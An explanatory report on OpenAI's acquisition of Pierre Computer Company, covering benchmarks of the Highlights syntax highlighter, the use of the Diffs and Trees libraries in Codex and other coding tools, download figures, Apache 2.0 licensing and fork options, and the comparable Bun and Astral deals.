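The figures compare the highlighters' median speeds, measured as the amount of code processed in a given time. All four files are large. Even the smallest would have about 7,500 lines at 40 characters a line, so the results are weak evidence of how the highlighters perform on a 50-line file.

Pierre also measured peak memory use with the TypeScript file. Highlights used 50 MiB, Shiki with the JavaScript engine 155 MiB, and Shiki with the WebAssembly engine 349 MiB. Each figure is the median of five runs in fresh processes. The totals include the JavaScript runtime's own memory, so the relative difference between the highlighters alone is larger than the roughly threefold and sevenfold differences between the totals.

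On 21 October, Pierre ran a test in the Chromium 153 browser. The test included gpu-lexer, an experimental highlighter from Vercel Labs that runs a small AI model on the computer's graphics chip. Ding explains in *27.5KB language-agnostic WebGPU syntax highlighter* that the model predicts each token's type from the surrounding code, without a grammar for each language.

The input was ten copies of `three.min.js`, a compact version of a 3D graphics library, which came to 5.56 million characters. Pierre ran each highlighter three times, each time after one warm-up run in a fresh worker, and reported the median:

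| Highlighter | Version | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.2.0 | 0.08 s | Tokens with colours |
| gpu-lexer | 0.0.2 | 0.40 s | Positions and kinds |
| Sugar High | 2.3.1 | 0.76 s | HTML |
| Prism.js | 1.30.0 | 0.99 s | HTML |
| Highlight.js | 11.12.0 | 1.35 s | HTML |
| Starry Night | 3.11.0 | 10.5 s | A tree of page elements |
| Shiki | 4.4.3 | 28.3 s | Tokens with colours |

Highlights was about 350 times as fast as Shiki and five times as fast as gpu-lexer.

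Pierre was testing its own product and so had an interest in the result, but there is some outside support for the other rows. On 8 September, Ding had already run gpu-lexer and the five older highlighters on the same input, also on an M4 Pro. Shiki took 30.4 seconds and gpu-lexer took 0.47. Pierre's results for these six tools are all within about a fifth of Ding's, so Pierre does not seem to have put its competitors at a disadvantage. Ding did not test Highlights, so the 0.08 seconds comes only from Pierre.

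### Why the ratios differ

Highlights was 157 times as fast as Shiki in one test and about 350 times as fast in another. The languages tested probably explain part of the difference between the two results. TypeScript's grammar is much more complicated than JSON's, so Shiki has more patterns to try, while a lexer can often choose what to do from the next character or two.

The browser test also used unusual code. `three.min.js` is minified, meaning a tool has removed unnecessary spaces and shortened names to make the file smaller. It has more tokens per thousand characters than the code people normally review. The first test also included writing the HTML, while the second stopped after producing the tokens.

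Differences in output matter even more in comparisons with the other highlighters. For the `10` in our line, gpu-lexer returns only the kind "number" and its start and end positions. Highlights and Shiki also work out its colour, and Prism.js wraps it in an HTML element. So gpu-lexer leaves some work to the application, while Prism.js does work that Highlights skipped in this test. The fairest comparison in the table is between Highlights and Shiki because both return tokens with colours, though they may not divide the code in exactly the same places.

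A test by another developer, TanStack, gives a better idea of speed on short pieces of code. TanStack, which makes the virtualization library that GitHub uses, compared its own highlighter with Shiki on 334 samples from its documentation. TanStack's highlighter took 4.6 milliseconds, while Shiki took 182, plus another 69 to start and load its languages. TanStack cautions that this is "not equivalent work", because Shiki's grammars are much more accurate.

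Shiki therefore needed only about half a millisecond per sample, so no reader would notice the time saved by a faster highlighter. Highlights is more useful when files are very large, code is streaming in or somebody is typing.

None of these tests measures how long a reader waits for a finished page. If an application takes 100 milliseconds to show a file and spends 30 of them on colouring, a highlighter that is 298 times faster reduces the total only to about 70, because the browser still has to build and paint the page.

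### How accurate are the colours?

Pierre notes that its browser test "measures speed only, not highlighting quality". The two can conflict, because a highlighter can save time by ignoring difficult cases. JavaScript has a well-known one:

```js
const half = total / 2;
const tick = /`/;
const pause = 10;
```

The slash on the first line means division. On the second line, the slashes enclose a regular expression that matches a backtick. If a lexer treated the first of those slashes as division, it would read the backtick as the start of a string. Such strings can span several lines, so the lexer would save the wrong state and colour the third line as a string too. Highlights may well handle this example correctly, but a speed test would not show whether it does.

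Pierre Computer Company says that Highlights can divide and classify code differently from Shiki, but it doesn't say how often. Ding found that 12.57% of gpu-lexer's labels, or about one in eight, differed from Shiki's on files that the model had not seen in training. That figure doesn't apply directly to Highlights, which works in a completely different way. In Pierre's table, gpu-lexer is the second-fastest highlighter and Shiki is the slowest, but the times in the table don't show how often their labels differ.

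Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the language. At least 95% of gpu-lexer's labels matched Shiki's in JavaScript and Python, but fewer than half did in Visual Basic and in Jinja, a language for page templates. Highlights has a separate lexer for each language, so its quality could vary too, especially among the newest lexers.

Disagreement with Shiki is not always a mistake. Ding compared several highlighters with Shiki on 1,069 files in 25 popular languages, reducing all their labels to nine kinds and giving more weight to languages that more people use:

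| Highlighter | Agreement with Shiki |
|---|---|
| gpu-lexer | 90.20% |
| Prism.js | 87.01% |
| Starry Night | 85.07% |
| Highlight.js | 84.65% |
| Sugar High | 76.33% |

Starry Night uses the same type of grammar as Shiki, yet it agrees with Shiki less often than gpu-lexer does. Its labels differ from Shiki's one time in seven, probably because the two often have different names for the same thing, such as "constant" in one and "variable" in the other, rather than because Starry Night is wrong each time. Languages that a highlighter does not support count as zero, which lowers some of the scores further.

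Pierre could run the same comparison on Highlights and check a sample of the disagreements by hand. That would show whether Highlights misreads code or just classifies it differently.

A wrong colour does less harm than a wrong diff, because Diffs compares the text and not the colours. But a reviewer who is skimming might still skip an executable line that the highlighter has coloured as a comment.

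### Switching from Shiki

Pierre advertises Highlights as a drop-in replacement for Shiki. For an application that uses Diffs with common languages and built-in themes, this is nearly true, because the developer has to change only one setting:

```js
preferredHighlighter: canUseWASM() ? 'highlights' : 'shiki-js'
```

The check is there because Highlights needs WebAssembly, which some browsers lack and some websites block for security reasons. It also needs SIMD instructions, which let a processor handle several values at once. If the check fails, this setting falls back to Shiki.

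Highlights takes more work to adopt in applications with their own languages or themes. A company that has written a TextMate grammar for an in-house language can use it in Shiki but not in Highlights. It would have to write a new lexer in WebAssembly Text, for which Pierre provides a build tool. Custom themes must be in the Zed editor's format, so a company with a TextMate theme would have to convert it.

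Such a company can't use Highlights for TypeScript and Shiki for its own language on the same page, because Diffs allows only one highlighter per page. The first component to start a highlighter sets it for the whole page, so if Shiki is already running, a component that requests Highlights gets Shiki. To change highlighters, the application has to remove every component that uses the old one. Each background worker and each server thread is also limited to one highlighter.

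Developers who use Highlights without Diffs have two more things to watch for:

- Highlights does not recognise languages by itself, whereas Diffs can usually work out the language from the file name. The application has to name the language, and an unknown name causes an error.
- Highlights returns HTML as bytes in memory that it may reuse. The application has to convert them to text or copy them before it highlights anything else, or the next result may overwrite them.

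Switching can also simplify an application, because Highlights usually needs no background workers. At the speed measured in Pierre's browser test, it could process more than half a million characters in the 8.3 milliseconds between updates on a 120 Hz screen. A cheap phone would process far fewer, though probably still enough for an ordinary file.

Highlights was still in beta in late November, and Pierre warned that its interface might change. Shiki remained the default highlighter in Diffs.

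## Use in Codex and in competing coding tools

In the Codex app, people meet Trees and Diffs after an agent has finished a task, when they have to decide what to keep.

### From a finished change to a decision

The programmer with the work timer might ask Codex to let users choose their own pauses. OpenAI says Codex can work directly in the project's folder, in a Git worktree (a second working copy that keeps the agent's edits separate) or in the cloud.

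When the agent finishes, the programmer opens the review pane. OpenAI's documentation, *Review*, explains that the pane reflects the state of the Git repository and not just the agent's work. The programmer's own uncommitted edits therefore appear alongside the agent's. The programmer can narrow the view to the agent's last turn or widen it to everything that has changed on the branch. The pane doesn't work for projects without Git.

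The review might then go like this:

1. The programmer looks through the changed files and expands the diff for the new settings page.
2. They run `/review`, which has Codex check the code. Its comments appear beside the lines they refer to.
3. They point at a line, press the plus button and write that a pause of zero minutes should not be possible.
4. They send Codex a message asking it to address the comments.
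5. Codex edits the code, and the programmer switches to the last-turn view to see only the new edits.
6. They stage the changes they want, which marks them for the next commit, and revert the others. They can do this for the whole diff, one file or a single hunk.
7. They commit the result, push it to the server and create a pull request, all within the app.

If the programmer stages only one of two hunks in a file, the file appears in both the staged and the unstaged view, because Git allows a file to be in both states.

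The app also has a pane for reviewing pull requests. *Inside the Codex App Workspace* (2026), a guide to the April version, says a developer can now take a pull request from the first branch to the final fix without leaving Codex.

OpenAI has not published how the app connects to Pierre's libraries. The table shows the most likely division of work, based on OpenAI's statement that people use the libraries when they browse files or review a change, and on what each library can do:

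| Step | Pierre's library | OpenAI's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a changed file | Trees draws the list | Gets the files and their status from Git |
| Reading the change | Diffs draws the old and new lines | Chooses which changes to show |
| Commenting on a line | Diffs keeps the comment beside the line | Stores the comment and gives it to the agent |
| Keeping or discarding a hunk | Diffs displays the hunk | Tells Git to stage or revert it |
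| Creating a pull request | None | Commits and pushes the code, then creates the request |

Trees and Diffs therefore affect how easily the programmer can find and read a change, while OpenAI's software controls what happens to it.

### Does Codex use Highlights or edit mode?

No public source settles this. OpenAI praised both in its announcement without saying that Codex uses either.

OpenAI's documentation suggests that Codex did not have edit mode at the time of writing. To change a line by hand, a programmer can Cmd-click it, which opens it in a separate code editor. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* also directed people to their own editor for manual changes. If reviewers could type directly into the diff, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it, although documentation is sometimes out of date.

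There is less evidence about the use of Highlights, because a user can't easily tell which highlighter coloured a piece of code. Shiki seems more likely to be in use, because it is the default in Diffs and Pierre had only recently released Highlights when OpenAI announced the deal.

### Other products that use the libraries

The show notes for Bos and Tolinski's podcast episode *Diffs, Trees, and VS Code 2.0* list Claude, Codex and Cursor among the major AI coding tools adopting Diffs, but don't specify which of Anthropic's Claude products are included. The guests, Alex Sexton and Amadeus De Marzi, were Pierre developers, so they were in a good position to know who was adopting the library but also had an interest in promoting it.

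OpenAI has since confirmed the claim about Codex. No known package manifest, licence notice or company statement confirms it for Claude or Cursor. Pierre Computer Company mentions Cursor on the Diffs home page only to say that developers can use the library to build a review interface like Cursor's.

Desktop Insights, a service that looks for known packages inside desktop programs, found Diffs in 26 of the 24,465 apps it tracks. It names 20 of them publicly, including T3 Code, LobeHub, Superset, Craft Agents and PostHog Code, and shows the other six only to paying or registered users. Several products appear once for Mac and once for Windows, so the 20 entries represent about 14 products. The service has no installation figures for any of them. Claude and Cursor are not among the 20, but either could be among the other six.

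In its scan of the Windows version of Codex, Desktop Insights' *Codex (9plm9xgg6vks)* lists 405 dependencies, none of them from Pierre. A scan can confirm that an app uses Diffs, but even a complete list can't rule it out, because developers often combine a program's JavaScript into a few large files before release, which can remove the package names that a scanner looks for. This version, from mid-2026, also may not yet have contained Pierre's libraries.

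Some smaller tools mention Diffs in their descriptions. One is opencode-diffs, a review plugin for the coding agent OpenCode. The plugin had three GitHub stars when ecosyste.ms listed it on its *npmjs.org "diffs" keyword* page. Another is diffing, a review tool that uses Diffs for syntax highlighting, according to the npm package information site Pkg Stats.

| Product | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
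| Codex | OpenAI's announcement | Trees and Diffs confirmed |
| DiffsHub | Pierre's source code | Trees and Diffs confirmed |
| T3 Code, LobeHub, Superset, Craft Agents, PostHog Code | Scan by Desktop Insights | Diffs confirmed |
| opencode-diffs, diffing | Their own descriptions | Diffs confirmed |
| Claude, Cursor | Podcast notes | Diffs reported, not confirmed |

Trees has far fewer confirmed users than Diffs, partly because nobody seems to have published a similar scan for it.

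### What the download figures show

Downloads of Diffs grew extremely quickly. In November 2025, when the package still had its earlier name, Socket's *@pierre/precision-diffs* page showed about 5,300 a week. By mid-June 2026, DepScope showed 1,858,950 a week, about 350 times as many. The readings in between come from several sites, some of which count by the month:

| Date | Published figure | Approximate weekly rate | Source |
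|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5,300 a week | 5,300 | Socket |
| Around April 2026 | 1,973,057 a month | 460,000 | Ecosyste.ms |
| End of April 2026 | 1,128,655 a week | 1.13 million | DepScope |
| May or June 2026 | 6,847,637, period not stated | 1.6 million, if monthly | Pkg Stats |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,858,950 a week | 1.86 million | DepScope |

The npm registry counts a download whenever a computer fetches the package, so 1.86 million downloads of Diffs do not mean 1.86 million users. Most of those computers may be running automated jobs. Suppose ten developers work on an app that includes Diffs, and a server tests the app 300 times a week. If every test starts with no saved packages, the tests add 300 downloads a week, even if no developer installs anything. A coding agent that starts each task in a fresh copy of the project can add more.

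Frequent releases can also raise the download count. Diffs went from 56 published versions at the end of April to 81 in mid-June, about one new version every two days. Many teams automatically rerun their tests with each new version of a package, which may download it several times.

The download figures can also undercount users, because the Codex app includes the libraries and npm doesn't record a download when someone installs the app. The growth in Diffs downloads shows that many more automated builds and developers' computers were fetching the library, but not how many people read code with it.

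### When a rival controls the library

If a competitor to Codex uses Diffs to display code changes, its installed copy will keep working, and using that copy does not give OpenAI access to the code that the competitor's customers review.

The acquisition changes who decides how the library develops. Pierre built Diffs for other companies' products, and amadeus wrote that code review should not be "something every team has to build from scratch". After the deal closes, the same developers will work for OpenAI, which has a competing app, Codex. OpenAI wants Codex to be the place where developers and agents take on their most ambitious projects. If Codex and a competitor need different bugs fixed, the developers will probably fix Codex's first. New features could also appear in Codex before OpenAI publishes them. Competitors may become more careful about reporting problems, because a detailed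 request can reveal what they are building.

OpenAI also has reasons to support outside users. They find bugs on devices and in projects that OpenAI might never test, and some contribute fixes. OpenAI has also said that it wants to advance source control across the industry, which would be difficult if other companies stopped trusting its libraries.

The competitor has four main options:

- **Keep updating.** This costs the least and brings every improvement, but leaves the company dependent on OpenAI's priorities. It can read the changes in each version before installing it.
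- **Stay on the current version.** This prevents unwanted changes but also means missing fixes. With a new version every two days, a frozen copy soon falls behind.
- **Maintain a fork.** The licence allows this, and copying the code is easy. Somebody has already republished an early version on npm under another name, with Pierre's instructions still in the readme, as Pkg Stats shows. Maintaining the copy is much harder, because the company would need people who understand CodeView's scrolling and memory management.
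- **Replace it.** The company could switch to another library or build its own display, which would take the most work at the start but give it full control.

A competitor could replace Diffs without rewriting everything, because Diffs gets its default text comparison from jsdiff and its default colours from Shiki, two independent projects it can use directly. The competitor would mainly have to replace the layout, comments and virtualization, and might not need virtualization for small changes.

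GitHub, for example, builds its own display. In February, it announced smoother scrolling and lower memory use for the largest pull requests (GitHub, 2026). The same update added a check of CODEOWNERS, a file that specifies who must review changes to each part of a project. A company with its own display can develop features like these together, but it has to pay for all the performance work that Pierre's users get free.

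Most competitors should probably keep using Diffs for now but test each version before adopting it. They can also put a small layer of their own code between the app and the library, so that switching later means changing only that layer instead of every screen that shows a diff. A fork makes more sense if OpenAI neglects the library or changes it in ways that suit only Codex. Several competitors could then share the work of maintaining the fork.

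### Reactions to the deal

Public reaction has been limited. Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and the makers of the smaller apps that use Diffs do not appear to have commented. Their silence is weak evidence about their plans, since companies do not normally announce that they are looking for a replacement.

Apart from the observers who saw the deal as a move against GitHub, most commentary came from technology news sites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acquires Pierre Computer to Supercharge Codex* (2026) quoted The Tech Buzz, which called the purchase an "aggressive push into the developer tools market". The Tech Buzz expected Pierre's technology to help Codex understand old code and find bugs, and suggested that Pierre needed OpenAI's computing power and AI models.

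Neither point applies well to the libraries, because Trees and Diffs display code without looking for bugs, and both run in an ordinary browser without an AI model. OpenAI's computing power might be more useful for Code Storage, but Pierre would benefit more clearly from reaching many more people through Codex.

Developers had already given their opinions of Diffs in May, in a Hacker News discussion of CodeView. In the comments that tech-for-dev reproduced, tomtom1337 called DiffsHub "a lovely experience to use", and darkamaul wished that GitHub would put the same effort into its own site. These comments came more than five months before the announcement, so they don't reflect opinions of OpenAI as the owner.

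### Do the displays help reviewers find faults?

No published study seems to have measured whether people find more faults in agent-written code when they use Trees or Diffs. Pierre and GitHub have mainly published figures on speed and memory. A faster page lets reviewers check files that otherwise wouldn't open, but a reviewer who can scroll through 5,000 lines without a pause may also read them less carefully.

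OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes how the company trained GPT-5-Codex to review code and find critical flaws. The model follows connections between files and can run the code and its tests. OpenAI evaluated the model's reviews, but that evaluation doesn't test the Diffs display. If the model misses a flaw, Diffs has no comment to show, and a person still has to notice the problem in the code.

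What a diff display emphasises may matter more than its speed. In the Hacker News discussion, the user joosters wanted less attention on how to draw a diff and more on how to show what had really changed. In joosters's example, a programmer adds one item to a long list of imports, the lines that bring in code from other files. An automatic formatter may then rearrange the list over several lines, so the diff shows ten changed lines for one new import. An agent's change can contain many such cases, each of which distracts the reviewer from edits that affect how the program behaves.

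To test both speed and emphasis, researchers could put known faults into a set of agent-written changes and randomly assign reviewers of similar experience to Diffs or a simpler display. They would record how many faults each group found, how many correct lines it reported as faulty and how long it took. The set should include both small and very large changes, because the displays may perform equally well on a 20-line edit and differ only when reviewers have to search hundreds of files.

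## What the licence and OpenAI's pledge guarantee

The licence gives a company that builds on Trees or Diffs legal rights to the versions Pierre has already published, while OpenAI's pledge is about future versions.

### Two promises in one sentence

OpenAI made the pledge in one sentence near the end of its acquisition announcement. According to Newsroom America's summary, Pierre's projects "will remain open-source" and OpenAI will continue to contribute to them.

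Outsiders could easily tell if OpenAI stopped keeping the projects open source, because a new version would come with a restrictive licence or without its source code. The promise to contribute is much harder to check, because anything from one small fix a year to a full-time team would satisfy it. Even so, the wording is firmer than in March, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "plans to support" the open-source products of Astral, a maker of Python tools.

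OpenAI set no minimum period for either promise, gave no release schedule and didn't say how many people would work on the libraries. Jornal 24 Horas' *OpenAI encaminha compra da Pierre Computer, startup rival do GitHub* (2026), citing Axios, says OpenAI would take on all of Pierre's roughly 15 developers and start building Code Storage into Codex in 2027. According to OpenAI, the small team that added an editor to Diffs also designed Code Storage's programming interface. Building Code Storage into Codex could therefore take up the time of the people who know Diffs best.

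The announcement doesn't mention any outside body that would oversee the libraries. By contrast, when OpenAI hired the founder of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw "will live in a foundation as an open source project", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. A foundation can own a project's name and accounts, so that no single company decides everything. Under the Pierre deal, those decisions would pass to OpenAI.

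OpenAI also did not name a licence. Deutscher understood the pledge to mean that Trees and Diffs would stay under "an open-source license", but those licences set different conditions. The GNU General Public License (GPL), for example, requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the source of the whole program on the same terms. A website that uses Diffs sends a copy to each visitor's browser, which generally counts as distribution. If OpenAI moved new versions to the GPL, it would still keep its pledge, but most competitors with closed-source products would have to stop updating their copies of the tools. There is no sign that OpenAI plans to do this.

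The licence and the pledge also don't guarantee that new products and add-ons will be open source. OpenAI could keep Diffs open source but release a new feature, such as structural comparison, in a separate closed package.

Users probably could not legally enforce OpenAI's pledge, because a general statement in a company announcement is not normally a contract with people who use free software. If OpenAI broke the pledge, it would mainly risk its reputation among developers, which matters because it wants them to use Codex.

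### Which packages have which licence

Pierre Computer Company was publishing Diffs under the Apache License 2.0 in June 2026, and DepScope listed Trees under the same licence in April. No known listing confirms the licences of Highlights or Words, Pierre's newer library for displaying Markdown.

| Package | Licence | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Diffs | Apache 2.0 | 1.2.11, June 2026 |
| Trees | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.0-beta.3, April 2026 |
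| Highlights | Not confirmed | Beta, November 2026 |
| Words | Not confirmed | Beta, November 2026 |

One licence may not cover everything in Pierre's public repository. In June, Ecosyste.ms' *pierrecomputer/pierre* listed a readme, a contributing guide, a code of conduct and a security policy, but no licence file for the repository as a whole, so developers should check the licence in the exact version of each package they install. Even when code is public on GitHub, copyright law normally reserves the right to copy and change it to the owner unless a licence says otherwise.

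### What Apache 2.0 allows

Under Apache 2.0, anyone may use, copy, change and sell the code without paying, even inside a closed-source product. For example, a company can make extensive changes to Diffs, use it in a review tool and keep those changes private.

The licence's conditions apply when a company passes the code on to others. The company has to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and state which files it changed. If the original includes a `NOTICE` file, the company also has to pass on the attributions in it. A company that changes only the colour of the separators in Diffs would mark the file it edited and put the licence and notices somewhere in its product, often on an "open-source licences" page.

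Apache 2.0 also covers patents, which many shorter licences do not mention. There's no evidence that Pierre holds a patent on the Inverse Sticky Technique, which CodeView uses for scrolling, but if it did, CodeView's users would have a free licence to the patent for that code. Users who sued anyone, claiming that Diffs infringed one of their own patents, would lose this patent licence.

The patent licence could eventually cover some of OpenAI's patents too. Apache 2.0 treats a company and its parent as one legal entity, so if Pierre became a subsidiary and kept publishing under this licence, OpenAI would probably license any of its patents that the new code needed.

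Users get no warranty. If a company built a code review tool with Diffs, and a bug in Diffs hid a changed line so that a reviewer approved a faulty payment program, the company could not normally recover its losses from Pierre.

The copyright and patent licences are both perpetual, and the owner can't withdraw them from users who follow the terms. If OpenAI buys Pierre, it takes over the copyright with these permissions already in place. A developer could still use version 1.2.11 of Diffs in 2036, even if OpenAI had stopped publishing the library years earlier.

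However, the licence doesn't oblige anybody to keep a copy online. The npm registry's rules provide some protection. After the first 72 hours, owners can remove a package themselves only if no other package depends on it, it has a single maintainer and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Diffs had five maintainers in June and far more than 300 weekly downloads, so Pierre could not remove it on its own. jsDelivr, a public service that delivers files from npm packages, also carries its own copies.

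A package on npm may also leave out the tests, the build scripts or the original source code, and Apache 2.0 doesn't require the owner to supply them. A company that may need to maintain Diffs should therefore keep a copy of the whole Git repository. GitHub users had forked it 133 times by June, but many people fork a repository only to propose a change and never update their copy.

### What the owner can still change

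The owner can put a different licence on the next version at any time. In *Closing Up*, Saidi (2026) describes doing this with the open-source project OnboardingKit. New versions are closed source and need a commercial licence, which can be free or paid. The old repository stays public under the MIT licence, and Saidi points out that "nothing is taken away from anyone who is using it". That is true of the code, but the old repository gets no more updates, including fixes.

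Saidi gave two reasons for the change. Fewer people were reporting problems or contributing, and AI companies could train models on everything Saidi published. Apache 2.0 would allow OpenAI to do the same with Diffs, though its reasons would be different, such as keeping a new feature out of competing products.

Code from outside contributors would not prevent this. Contributors usually keep the copyright in their code, and some projects ask them to sign a contributor licence agreement that gives the owner extra rights. It is not clear whether Pierre uses one, but it makes little difference under Apache 2.0. Unless contributors state otherwise, their code is covered by the same licence, which lets anyone include it in a proprietary product if they keep the notices. An agreement matters much more under a licence like the GPL, where the owner would otherwise need each contributor's permission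 to use their code in a proprietary product.

The owner also controls the official packages. Pierre marks the publishing instructions in the Diffs readme as "Applicable to the Pierre team only". Outsiders can propose a fix, but the team decides whether to accept it and when to release it. The team can also add a warning on npm that developers see when they install an old version.

Users may notice slow bug fixes long before any change of licence. The repository had 63 open issues in June. If that number rose to 600 and nobody replied, Diffs would still be open source, but a company whose review page broke would have to fix the problem itself.

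### If a future version of Diffs became proprietary

Suppose a small company sells a code review tool that uses Diffs. Version 1.9.0 is under Apache 2.0, but version 1.10.0 has a new licence that bans its use in products that compete with Codex. The company's project contains this line:

```json
"@pierre/diffs": "^1.9.0"
```

With the `^` sign, npm accepts any later version below 2.0.0. The next time a developer updates the project's packages, npm may install 1.10.0, because it doesn't check whether the licence has changed. Many companies use a separate program that reports new licences before a release. Without one, a company might ship the restricted version by accident.

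If it notices in time, it can stay on 1.9.0, but sooner or later a browser update or a security flaw will require a fix. The company then decides to start a fork:

1. It finds the last commit in which Diffs was still under Apache 2.0 and copies the repository from that point.
2. It gives the package a new name, keeps the old notices and marks the files it changes.
3. It repairs the fault and publishes the result on npm as version 1.9.1 of `@example/diffs`.
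4. It changes one line in its own project:

```json
"@pierre/diffs": "npm:@example/diffs@1.9.1"
```

This line tells npm to install the fork under the old name, so the company doesn't have to edit every file that uses Diffs. The harder work starts afterwards, when the company has to maintain the fork:

| What the fork keeps | What it has to replace |
|---|---|
| All the code in 1.9.0 and its history | Every later fix and feature |
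| The patent licence for that code | Any patent rights that newer features need |
| jsdiff, Shiki and other outside packages | Pierre's theme packages, if their licences also change |
| The tests inside the package | The package name, website and publishing accounts |
| The right to say that it is based on Diffs | Pierre's name and logo |
| | The developers who understand the code |

In June, Diffs depended on seven other packages, of which Pierre made two, `@pierre/theme` and `@pierre/theming`. The company could keep using the last open versions of those two in its fork, or copy them too. Pierre keeps the documentation site in the shared repository, but the Diffs package's licence may not cover it, so the company might have to write its own documentation.

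A fork's name needs care because Apache 2.0 doesn't give the fork any rights to Pierre's trademarks. Pkg Stats' *ahmed-precision-diffs* shows that the readme for a renamed copy of Diffs already on npm still credits Pierre, so developers could easily think Pierre maintains it.

The company also can't copy a fix from 1.10.0 into its fork. It has to write its own, preferably without looking at the restricted code. But OpenAI could copy the fork's fixes into its proprietary version as long as the fork stayed under Apache 2.0.

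### What happened to Terraform

The best-known recent fork of this kind is of Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other cloud services from text files. In August 2023, its owner, HashiCorp, announced that future versions would move from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source licence, to the Business Source License. Most people could still use Terraform for free and read its code, but other companies could no longer build competing commercial products on new versions.

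The Mozilla licence requires changed files to stay under the same terms, so HashiCorp needed additional rights to put other people's contributions under a stricter licence. It had asked contributors to sign an agreement granting those rights.

Several companies whose products depended on Terraform asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision. When it did not, they copied the last open version, and in September the Linux Foundation took on the fork as OpenTofu. OpenTofu's backers pledged to pay for more than a dozen full-time engineers for at least five years. The first stable version came out in January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement.

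OpenTofu kept the code but had to replace much of what surrounded it. Users now type `tofu` instead of `terraform`. HashiCorp allowed only its own products to use its online registry of add-ons, so OpenTofu built another registry. In April 2024, HashiCorp accused the project of copying code from a restricted version. OpenTofu denied this and published an analysis tracing the code to older, open-source files.

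The fork has lasted, and it soon added features such as encryption for the file that records what Terraform has set up. In 2025, IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp, and OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports many open-source projects for running software on servers. Terraform is still under the Business Source License, but each version returns to the Mozilla licence four years after its release. The first restricted version, released in October 2023, will become open source in October 2027.

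A fork of Diffs would take less work to maintain than OpenTofu, because Diffs does not have to keep up with hundreds of cloud services. But it might attract less help. Some of OpenTofu's backers had built their whole business on Terraform, while a company that uses Diffs can switch to another tool for displaying diffs. When OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, a commenter in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, a discussion on the Python forum, wrote that the worst outcome would be a fork, "provided enough people gather around such efforts". For Diffs, help would most likely come from companies with very large reviews, which would have the most trouble replacing CodeView.

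### Work since the announcement

Pierre has kept working on its libraries since 4 November. By late November, it had added more languages to Highlights and moved edit mode to beta.

It has also published measurements of Words, dated 16 November. Words updates the page as each part of an AI model's answer arrives. Models often write their answers in Markdown, a text format that uses symbols for formatting, such as asterisks for bold type. Like Highlights, Words is written by hand in WebAssembly Text.

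Pierre compared Words with Streamdown, another library for streaming Markdown, by sending both a 5.4 KiB code review in small pieces. Pierre reports these results from Chromium on an M4 Pro computer:

| | Words | Streamdown |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for all updates | 11.6 ms | 70.2 ms |
| JavaScript memory kept afterwards | 0.5 MB | 11 MB |
| Download with 148 languages | 253.6 KB | 1,057.8 KB |

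Words took about a sixth as long as Streamdown, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in an answer this short. The review arrived in about 22 pieces, so each update took around 0.5 milliseconds with Words and 3.2 with Streamdown. Both fit easily between two refreshes of a 60 Hz screen. The difference would matter more on a slow phone or in a much longer answer.

The memory comparison favours Words because it leaves out WebAssembly memory, which Words uses and an ordinary JavaScript library does not. Streamdown loads languages only when a page needs them, so a page that shows two or three languages downloads much less than the table suggests.

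In a separate test that converted the same document to HTML, Words processed 449.2 MiB a second. The native version of md4x, a rival library, reached 234.9, and the popular markdown-it reached 26.1. At those speeds, Words would take about 0.012 milliseconds to convert the document, and markdown-it would still take only about 0.2.

Pierre published the test code and raw browser results, so other developers can check much of this. But they can't reproduce the browser tests exactly, because Pierre ran them with changes it had not yet committed to the repository.

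Words is a sign that Pierre's team kept developing new tools in public after the announcement, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will keep its pledge. Twelve days is a short time to build and measure a new library, so much of the work probably began earlier. The deal had also not closed, so the work was Pierre's own.

The first real test of OpenAI's pledge will come after the acquisition closes. In the first half of 2026, Pierre released a new version of Diffs every two or three days on average. A mature library needs fewer releases, so a slower pace would not prove neglect. But if releases became rare while the number of open issues kept rising, users would have good reason to doubt OpenAI's promise to contribute.

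## How similar promises for Bun and Astral have held

Two other makers of open-source developer tools agreed to join AI companies in the year before the Pierre announcement. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes the Python tools uv and Ruff. Anthropic has owned Bun for a year, but OpenAI's purchase of Astral may not have closed yet.

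### What the companies promised

Bun announced on 2 December 2025 that it was joining Anthropic (Willison, 2025). Bun runs programs and tests, installs packages and bundles code. It had about 7.2 million downloads a month and no revenue.

Anthropic wrote that Bun "will remain open source and MIT-licensed". Like Apache 2.0, the MIT licence lets other companies use the code in closed products. In its own announcement, Bun also promised that the same team would keep working in public on GitHub, that the project would stay "extremely actively maintained", and that "Bun will ship faster". The deal has closed. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner (2026), wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic had bought the company in December and that he and others on the team now work at Anthropic.

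OpenAI announced the Astral deal on 19 March 2026. Astral's tools install Python packages, check code for mistakes and format it, and together they had hundreds of millions of downloads a month. OpenAI promised to support the tools after the deal closed. Astral promised to "keep building in the open, alongside our community", but neither company named a licence.

In late October, Astral's *High-performance Python tooling* page still described the tools as "permissively licensed" and had a banner reading "Astral to join OpenAI". There was no notice that the sale had closed, so OpenAI's promise may not have taken effect yet.

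Both announcements also left out pyx, a paid registry for Python packages that Astral was developing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI was clearer with Pierre's paying customers, saying they could keep using Code Storage after the acquisition closed.

### Seven months after each announcement

The two projects are easiest to compare at the same distance from their announcements. For Bun, seven months ended in early July 2026, and for Astral in late October:

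| | Bun | Astral |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Closed | Closing not confirmed |
| Licence | MIT, no known change | Permissive, no known change |
| Releases | At least one a month until May, none in June | No figures in either company's statements |
| Open pull requests | 1,277 from Bun's bot alone | No figures in either company's statements |
| Change of direction | Port to another programming language | None announced |
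| Forks | No major one known | Offers to support one, no major one known |

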